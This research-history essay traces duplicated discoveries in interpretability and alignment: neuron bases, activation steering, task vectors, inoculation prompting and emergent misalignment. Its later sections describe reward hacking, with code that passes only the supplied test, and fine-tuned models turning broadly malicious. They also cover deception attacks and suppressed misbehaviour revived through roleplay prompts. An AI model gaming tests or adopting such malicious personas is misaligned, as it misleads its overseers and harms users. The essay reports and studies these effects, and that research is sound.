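In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic defended neurons on different grounds in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

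It is unclear whether the essay and the Anthropic study count as a duplicated result. They support a similar conclusion, but the 90% is an estimate of how many neurons have one main function across all texts, while the 1% concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion. A neuron with three unrelated functions could pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it performed only one at a time. The dates do not establish independence either, because the Anthropic study appeared more than a month after Cammarata's widely read essay, which is long enough to run experiments on models that anyone can download. Arora and colleagues had made the central claim about neurons ten months before it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports further results, but it is a follow-up, since it comes from Goodfire and has Cammarata as a co-author.

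Other researchers doubt how much the new results prove. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. The two positions are partly compatible, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer.

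Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the number needed to explain a single prediction is a problem, and it grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons they tested in one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

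Neurons have a clear practical advantage because nobody has to train a dictionary to use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons picked out by an AI agent or a simple search usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searching for keywords or similar passages. Not all of Anthropic's researchers have returned to neurons, however. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described neurons as polysemantic and used dictionary learning to separate their features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

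## How did several groups come to steer models through their activations?

To steer a model, researchers choose a behaviour, such as flattery, find a direction that corresponds to it, and add that direction to the activations while the model generates text. This changes the output without changing any weights. With sparse autoencoders, by contrast, researchers find directions first and interpret them afterwards. At least five groups published versions of steering in 2022 and 2023.

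### How steering works

In the commonest version, researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the activations at one layer, subtract, and average the differences to get a steering vector $v$. During generation, a program adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ at that layer, and the later layers carry on from the result:

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

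Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two texts in pair $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the aim is to make the model agree with the user more often.

| Pair | Text that agrees | Text that disagrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

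The average difference is (2, 0). The second activation reflects other differences between the texts, which cancel out in the average. If the activations for a new question are (−1, 3), steering with a strength of 1.5 changes them to (2, 3). If the later layers compute the probability of agreeing as $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the first activation, steering raises that probability from 27% to 88%.

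A single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Asked to continue "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

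### From image generators to language models

The arithmetic came from work on images. In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues studied a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a face. They averaged the lists for faces with some attribute, such as a smile, and subtracted the average for faces without it. Adding the resulting direction to the list for a new face could make that face smile.

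Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did something similar with text. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it to the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model made the model write a chosen sentence. This worked almost perfectly at layers 6 and 7 of the model's 12. They then found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the last word to "tasty".

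Their method needs a new round of optimisation for every sentence. In 2023 two groups avoided this by reading the vector directly from the model's activations. Turner and colleagues had already steered a maze-solving network by combining its activations on different mazes. They described their method in a forum post in May and a preprint in August. In a later version of the paper, a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs, compared with about 2% normally.

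In *Inference-Time Intervention*, posted in June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make models answer more truthfully. An attention layer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true from false answers, and selected the 48 heads where it worked best. They then shifted those heads' activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. In a separate test on LLaMA itself, the same kind of shift raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction gave only 31.2%, so the improvement came from the chosen direction and not just from disturbing the model.

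Two broader papers followed. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other concepts in *Representation Engineering*, and used them to monitor and steer models. In December, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two texts in each of their contrastive pairs contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter.

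| Version | How it obtains the vector | Examples it needs | Where it adds the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani, May 2022 | Gradient descent for each sentence, then a difference of averages | 100 of each kind, though 10 also worked fairly well | One layer, at the first token |
| Turner, May 2023 | Difference between two prompts | One pair | One layer, near the start of the text |
| Li, June 2023 | Difference between the averages for true and false answers | As few as 40 | 48 attention heads, at every generated token |
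| Zou, October 2023 | Main direction among many differences, or a new difference for each input | Usually 5 to 128 | Often several layers |
| Panickssery, December 2023 | Average difference between paired answers | Hundreds of pairs | One layer, at every token after the prompt |

### Which versions are duplicates?

Turner's and Li's methods are a concurrent discovery. Both add the difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts, but they differ in where they add it and how many examples they use. Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed its method independently. Li's group had almost certainly run its main experiments before the forum post appeared, because its paper was published at NeurIPS 2023, whose submission deadline was 17 May, only four days after the post. The June 2024 revision of the paper does cite the post as earlier work, and the three and a half weeks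 between the post and the first preprint would have been long enough to copy such a simple idea.

Subramani's method has the same aim as the 2023 methods and also subtracts averages. But the 2023 methods aren't rediscoveries of it, because they needed a further idea, that ordinary activations can replace the optimised vectors. They build on it to some extent. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani's group for the term "steering vector", and also cite the image generators as forerunners.

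The last two versions in the table are follow-ups. Panickssery's formula averages Turner's over many pairs, and Turner co-wrote the paper. Zou and colleagues cite Turner's posts and preprint, Li's paper and some early posts by Panickssery, and describe their own methods as building on this line of work. Their project had 21 authors and many experiments, so it may have begun before some of those sources appeared, but they don't claim to have found steering independently.

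### A task as a vector

In October 2023, two groups trying to explain in-context learning found a related effect and posted their papers a day apart. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". Both groups asked whether the model first condenses the examples into a representation of the task, and both extracted such a representation as a vector.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on examples of a task followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and recorded the vector of activations at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the activations at its arrow with the recorded vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, the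 models kept only 10–20%. The vector could also override the prompt. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with almost the same method. They averaged the activations at the last token of many prompts for the same task, and added the average to the activations for a new word. For antonyms, this gave the right answer 24.3% of the time. To improve on this, they looked for the attention heads that carried the task. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which hide the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct examples. They then built a vector by summing the average outputs of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer. On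 six tasks, adding this vector raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-J from 5.5% to 57.5% without any examples in the prompt. Averaging a whole layer's activations reached only 9.5%.

This is a second concurrent discovery. The finding is the same and the mechanism is very similar, although Todd's group went further in locating the source of the vector. Todd and colleagues write that Hendel's group independently observed a "cousin" of function vectors, and *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also describes the two discoveries as independent. The papers appeared a day apart, which is too short a time to have copied the experiments. Both groups cite the 2022 papers that compared in-context learning with gradient descent, so they were working on the same open question. Jack Merullo and colleagues had described a similar effect of a single vector that May,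 and Hendel and colleagues call that work concurrent too.

In November, Sheng Liu and colleagues published "in-context vectors", which *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) lists as a third concurrent version. All three methods aim to replace examples in the prompt with a vector. But according to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), Liu's group computed the vector from differences between positive and negative examples, as Panickssery's did. This makes their method closer to steering than to Hendel's or Todd's methods. Turner and colleagues say Liu's method came after their own work, which establishes the order but not whether Liu's group took the idea from them.

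### How well does steering work?

For several years most steering methods did worse than simply asking the model for the behaviour. Wu and colleagues showed this with *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Another language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the user's instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

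$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

This penalises a method that does badly on any one of them. Marks of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.5.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced FLAS, the first learned method that consistently beats prompting on this benchmark, in *Beyond Steering Vector*. They report the following scores for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

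| Method | 2B, training concepts | 9B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.151 | 0.191 | – | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

The dashes mark methods that can't handle a new concept without new data or training. HyperSteer trains a network to produce a vector from a description of the concept. It narrowly beat prompting on the concepts it had trained on, but not on others. The figures for sparse autoencoders may be too low, since *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning results by using supervision to choose and label the features.

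FLAS replaces the fixed vector with a network that takes the current activations and a description of the concept as input. The network moves the activations in three small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and it can move each token differently. The idea of moving activations along a velocity comes from flow matching, but the network is trained on predicting the text of answers that contain the concept. Multiple steps aren't essential, since FLAS with a single step still scored 0.837 on new concepts with the smaller model, higher than prompting.

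FLAS has lost some of what made steering attractive, though. Turner's method needs two prompts and no training, while the version of FLAS for the smaller model has 97.6 million trained weights and overtook prompting only with somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. FLAS's lead over prompting on new concepts also fell from 0.253 with the smaller model to 0.022 with the larger one, because prompting improved much more. Both models are small by current standards, so prompting may well lead again on the largest ones.

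Prompting and steering can also work together. Panickssery and colleagues prompted their models to show each of seven behaviours. In the larger of the two models, adding the steering vector for the behaviour strengthened five of the seven further. For example, the average probability of an answer showing corrigibility (a model's acceptance of changes to itself) rose from 0.79 to 0.93. But sycophancy and refusal fell slightly, although the vectors were meant to increase them.

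### Why steering fails

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested Panickssery's method on 36 behaviours with Llama 2. It worked on average, but in about a third of the test cases it made the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked best when the differences between the paired texts all pointed in similar directions. In the worked example, every pair moved the first activation by 2. If the pairs had moved the activations in unrelated directions, their average would have described none of them well.

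A fixed vector also stays the same however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. In the worked example, steering adds 3 to the first activation whether it starts at −1 or at 4. The right amount for one question can be far too much for another, and adding too much makes the text incoherent or repetitive. Braun (2025) also notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors often work poorly on prompts unlike the ones used to produce them.

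The largest test so far, in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models and covered 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing in a caring tone. An output counted as a success if it included the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Depending on the model and method, 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded. These figures average over many steering strengths, including some far too weak or too strong, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. But the right strength varied between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. Simple features of the text, such as emojis and capital letters, were harder to steer than tone or topic.

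### Did the versions confirm each other?

These separate discoveries confirmed that the basic effect is real. Turner's and Li's groups found it independently, using different models for different purposes, and the task vector experiments showed that adding or replacing activations could also make a model carry out a task. Several groups found that the method works best partway through the network, well before the end. The best layer was about halfway through for Subramani's group and layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama model for Panickssery's. Todd's group got strong results about a third of the way through.

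The versions gave much weaker evidence that steering is reliable. Later groups built on earlier methods, so most of them kept the fixed vector and its weaknesses. They also chose their own tests, so methods were hard to compare before AxBench. Some problems were already visible in 2023. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, LLaMA scored 49.5% with a few example answers in the prompt and 43.5% with steering. Zou and colleagues recognised that a fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction, and proposed computing a new difference for each input. This worked better but required extra passes through the model.

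Few researchers had examined which activations to record until *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied that choice while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Steering with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had answered, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Steering with activations averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour, a common choice in work on writing style, succeeded 19.8% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in what the model is about to do. Hendel's and Todd's groups had been taking their vectors from just before the model answered since 2023, because they were looking for the task it was about to perform.

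## Have training methods and findings in alignment been duplicated?

Two alignment results from 2025 about what models learn during fine-tuning have unusually well documented histories. The first is inoculation prompting, a training method that two groups developed separately and released on the same day. The second is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly.

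### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A model often learns a useful skill and a bad habit from the same training data. For instance, a set of programming solutions may include code that passes the supplied test by returning the expected answer without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, getting a good score without doing the intended task. Inoculation prompting keeps these examples but adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the bad habit. Developers remove the instruction after training, and the model then shows the habit much less than if it had trained on the same answers without the instruction.

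The simplest demonstration comes from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with the answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish, and the model then used Spanish and capitals even in unrelated conversations. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and almost never used capitals.

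Both groups explain the effect by how little the model has left to learn. Suppose one activation $a$ sets the probability $p$ of answering in Spanish. Training on a Spanish answer lowers the loss $-\log p$, and the derivative gives the strength of the push on $a$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial a} = -(1-p)$$

If the model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, training pushes it toward Spanish with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the strength is only 0.05. Capitals are as unlikely as before, so the model still learns them.

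In a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful skill. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on programming solutions that worked only for the test in the prompt, then checked its code against that test and two hidden ones. The added instructions included "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

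They found similar benefits in three other settings: flattery in maths tutoring, toxic replies on Reddit, and restaurant ratings that depended wrongly on whether a review mentioned ambiance. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four comparisons. But wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more effectively than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

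### How independent were the groups?

The groups' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, says they learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, but early enough to agree on a name and a release date. Tan's group had proposed the name. The lag of zero therefore reflects an agreement. The evidence that the groups worked independently is their matching account and how little their experiments have in common. Tan and colleagues also thank Samuel Marks, a co-author of the other paper, for feedback, so the late contact went beyond scheduling.

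Several related versions appeared the same year.

| Version | First public | How it brings out the behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Betley's control experiment | February 2025 | Users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes |
| Runjin Chen's preventative steering | July 2025 | A steering vector for the unwanted trait |
| Tan and colleagues | October 2025 | An instruction in the system prompt, ahead of the conversation |
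| Wichers and colleagues | October 2025 | An instruction in the user's message |
| Azarbal's recontextualization | October 2025 | Different prompts for generating answers and for training on them |

The control experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues is a strong common source for the later work. They had found that training on insecure code made models broadly malicious, but that the effect disappeared in their tests if the users in the training data asked for such code for a legitimate purpose. Tan co-wrote that paper, and Wichers and colleagues cite it as having already shown that inoculation prevents emergent misalignment. Both later groups turned the control into a general training method.

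Runjin Chen and colleagues reported the same mechanism in July. They added a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. Tan and colleagues report that Chen's paper also covered "preventative prompting", and describe their own work as extending such findings. Either October group had time to take the idea from Chen's paper, though neither says it did.

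Ariana Azarbal and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning. The joint announcement calls this work concurrent, but it doesn't count as a third independent discovery because Azarbal and Wichers each co-wrote the other's paper.

### Does any distinctive prompt work?

The most direct criticism came from two of Tan's co-authors. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed text in its training prompts, so removing the text weakens the behaviour, whatever the text was about. They repeated experiments from both October papers and found that irrelevant sentences, such as one about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed some traits. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed desired traits as well as unwanted ones. Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways usually restored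 the desired traits, but in many cases it also restored the unwanted trait.

Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect this explains, but they still think that real inoculation accounts for most of it when the method succeeds. The original controls support this view. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but left out the part about errors in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

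*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides better evidence. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts requesting the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which would not be expected if the models had merely tied their misbehaviour to that prompt.

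The suppressed behaviour is also often easy to bring back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so by default, but they did nearly every time when told to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often made them call themselves Hitler.

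The control experiment from February 2025 has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on the "educational" requests seemed well behaved on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as class material. The earlier GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are better at reviving a behaviour when they put the model into an internal state like the one it had during inoculated training. That result is a correlation from two behaviours in one model family.

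Training a model on its own answers seems to help. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. This is relevant to Anthropic's use of inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well there, whereas Wichers's group needed specific ones for fine-tuning on fixed answers.

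Two other papers report further limits to the method. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisits the maths-tutoring task with a test designed to rule out shortcuts, and finds that inoculated models rarely correct the user's mistake. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes a variant, reports that the prompts often fail to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. According to the groups' own explanation, prompts that fail in this way should give little protection.

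### A finding that depended on luck

Research on emergent misalignment began with a side experiment. In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Betley recalls that by October 2024 the team had submitted a paper to ICLR on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The paper was good enough to post, but the team kept adding experiments. One of them, which had already failed once, tested whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so.

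While trying out the trained model, Betley asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. The experiment was about code, and Betley doesn't know what prompted the question. Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but eventually gave a clearly hostile answer when they asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs.

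The team could easily have missed this. The model gives misaligned answers to the final version of that last question only about 5% of the time, so ten attempts would have had about a 40% chance of turning one up. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect was very weak. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, co-author Owain Evans said that the people in a small survey had not expected the result.

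Earlier in February 2025, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues came close to discovering emergent misalignment. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, they fine-tuned two models on 100 false answers to trivia questions. They then gave the models 150 provocative prompts and recorded the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, of the most toxic of ten answers to each. The average rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggested that models trained on wrong facts might also infer wrong norms, which resembles the idea behind emergent misalignment.

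The work was almost certainly independent, but its evidence was much weaker. Vaugrante and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on true answers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the increase. Several of the toxic answers were also short falsehoods in reply to loaded questions, roughly what the models had been trained to produce. Betley's team had trained comparison models on secure code, and its misaligned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The Stuttgart study is best counted as a near miss, though a few more controls and open-ended questions might have made it a duplicate.

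### The search for an explanation

Several groups tried to explain emergent misalignment at the same time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

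Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those outputs more likely, and the model then shows the character's other behaviors too. Some of their reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" while working out an answer.

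The same month, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction with similar effects using a simpler method, a steering vector made from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and removing that direction improved models that had become misaligned through different training data. Wang and colleagues call this work concurrent. The two groups used different models and methods, and OpenAI's experiments were too extensive to have been a quick copy. Both groups built on Betley's paper and discovered the same mechanism concurrently, but only OpenAI interpreted the direction as a character.

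Two other June papers were more about when the effect occurs than about its internal cause. Edward Turner and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Soligo's, reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion weights. James Chua and colleagues extended it to reasoning models, but his coauthors included Betley and Evans, so the original team was continuing its own work.

Betley's team found the effect by asking a question outside the purpose of its experiment. Four months later, the groups looking for an explanation had a precise question, a public dataset, test prompts known to reveal the problem, and established methods for finding directions in activations. This makes it much less surprising that two groups found similar directions in the same month.

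The explanation has held up fairly well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced these features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. But the character doesn't have to be active all the time. Wang and colleagues had restored good behaviour on their ordinary test questions by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues later retrained misaligned models on 10,000 harmless conversations and still got occasional misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as code.

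## What does a duplicate, or the lack of one, show about what rivals would have done?

If two groups publish the same result within weeks of each other, the field would have had it almost as soon with only one of them. But a simple model shows why a result with no duplicate wouldn't necessarily have come much later without its discoverers.

### A model of rival groups

Suppose that when a group publishes a result, $N$ rival groups are working towards it. Each succeeds at a rate of $r$ per month, regardless of how long it has been trying or how the others are doing. Together they succeed at a rate of $Nr$, so

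$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{Nr}, \qquad \Pr(\text{second discovery within } T \text{ months}) = 1 - e^{-NrT}$$

The expected wait is also how much later the result would have arrived, on average, if the group that published it had never existed.

With five rivals that would each need two years on average, $N = 5$ and $r = 1/24$. The expected wait for a second discovery is 4.8 months, and the chance of one within six months is $1 - e^{-1.25}$, or 71%. But rivals may stop once they see the result in print. If a rival's work appears only when it is finished within a month of the first discovery, the chance of a visible duplicate is $1 - e^{-5/24}$, or 19%. About four in five of these results would then look like singletons, even though a rival would have reached them in less than five months on average.

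| Rivals | Expected wait | Second discovery within six months, if rivals carry on | Visible duplicate, if rivals stop after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 22% | 4% |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 71% | 19% |
| 20 | 1.2 months | 99% | 57% |

The lack of a duplicate is therefore weak evidence that a result had no rivals. Suppose half of all results have five such rivals and the other half have none. Among the results with no visible duplicate, 45% would still have had five rivals. That share would be 22% if rivals always carried on and duplicates were counted after six months.

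### Do rivals really stop?

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. The rate isn't constant, because a group that started last week usually can't finish tomorrow. Some groups have far more computing power than others. The number of rivals is usually a guess, and it may be zero if nobody else has thought of the question, as was perhaps true of emergent misalignment. Rivals also learn from the same papers and tools, so they tend to succeed at around the same time.

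The best data come from structural biology and cover whether rivals stop when they are scooped. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before any of them released it. About 85% of the scooped projects still led to a publication, and losing the race made publication only 2.6% less likely, so being scooped evidently doesn't stop rivals that have already finished the work.

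Teams that were still working when a competitor published took 1.3 years longer to get from their data to a deposit than teams that had already deposited. In that time they tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does, and build on the competitor's findings. Their papers could easily be mistaken for follow-ups, although the teams had begun the work independently.

Other teams give up without leaving a record, and pessimism may make this more common. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, who put the chance of publishing a scooped project at 66%, well below the true figure. If machine learning researchers are similarly pessimistic, they probably abandon some duplicates they could have published.

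### Failures and secrets

Failed attempts also go unrecorded. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning researchers often abandon a method that doesn't beat the best existing one, because it is unlikely to be published. Other groups then try similar methods without knowing about the earlier failures. The paper argues this without measuring it, and its example of parallel work is two successes, the image recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG.

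Karl and colleagues also cite a 2021 economic model in which competing researchers benefit from publishing their failures only if the competition isn't too fierce. If that is right, failures are hardest to find in the most contested areas.

A discovery saved the field very little time if five other groups already had the result but hadn't published it. If twenty groups had instead tried and failed without publishing their failures, $r$ was low, and the discovery may have saved the field years.

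Companies can keep even important successes secret, as OpenAI did with the method behind o1. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

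Outsiders can't tell from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and so whether this was a concurrent discovery. If a university group publishes one of the weaknesses next year, its paper may well look like a singleton.

### Two groups with the same question and the same AI model

A visible duplicate can also mislead if both groups depended on a common source. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes an extreme case from July 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at an institute in Berkeley. Ragavan worked on it alone, and Sahai with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara. Both efforts used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan and the Sahai-Ananth team submitted their proofs to arXiv on 23 July, three hours and 18 minutes apart.

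The question concerned unclonable encryption. An attacker intercepts a message encoded in quantum particles and splits it between two accomplices, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate. Both then learn the key, and they win if both recover the message. If the message is one bit, they can win half the time by both guessing 0. The aim is an efficient scheme that keeps their chance of winning very close to one half.

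Both papers use $n$ qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. There are three standard measurements of a qubit, called X, Y and Z, and each gives +1 or −1. For each qubit, the key names one of these measurements or says to ignore the qubit. The sender prepares the qubits so that the results of the named measurements multiply to +1 for one message and −1 for the other. This gives $4^n - 1$ usable keys, since a key that ignores every qubit is useless. Both groups proved that

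$$\Pr(\text{Bob and Charlie both succeed}) \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{4^n - 1}}$$

With 20 qubits, Bob and Charlie win at most 50.05% of the time.

In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls the construction and proof in Ananth and Sahai's duplicate "essentially identical" to his. The only substantive difference is in the proof of one lemma, which limits how closely Bob's and Charlie's guesses can both track the message. Ragavan's proof uses the signs that appear when one swaps the order of two measurements, while Ananth and Sahai's uses the fact that different measurements are mathematically at right angles.

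The groups had used the model in different ways. Ragavan checked its progress between rounds. The early rounds produced only weaker bounds, mostly by a different technique, so he pushed it towards simpler methods. It found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a UCLA system that helps AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. Since both groups reached the same scheme and proof, neither's way of working seems to have been essential.

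Without Ragavan the result would have appeared at the same time, and without Ananth and Sahai it would have appeared three hours later. This short lag is evidence of how easy the problem had become with the AI model, but it doesn't show how soon people would have solved it unaided. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. With the model, he needed about two weeks. If that is typical, $r$ rose to about 2 per month for everyone with access, and the expected wait for one of five rivals to solve the problem would be only three days.

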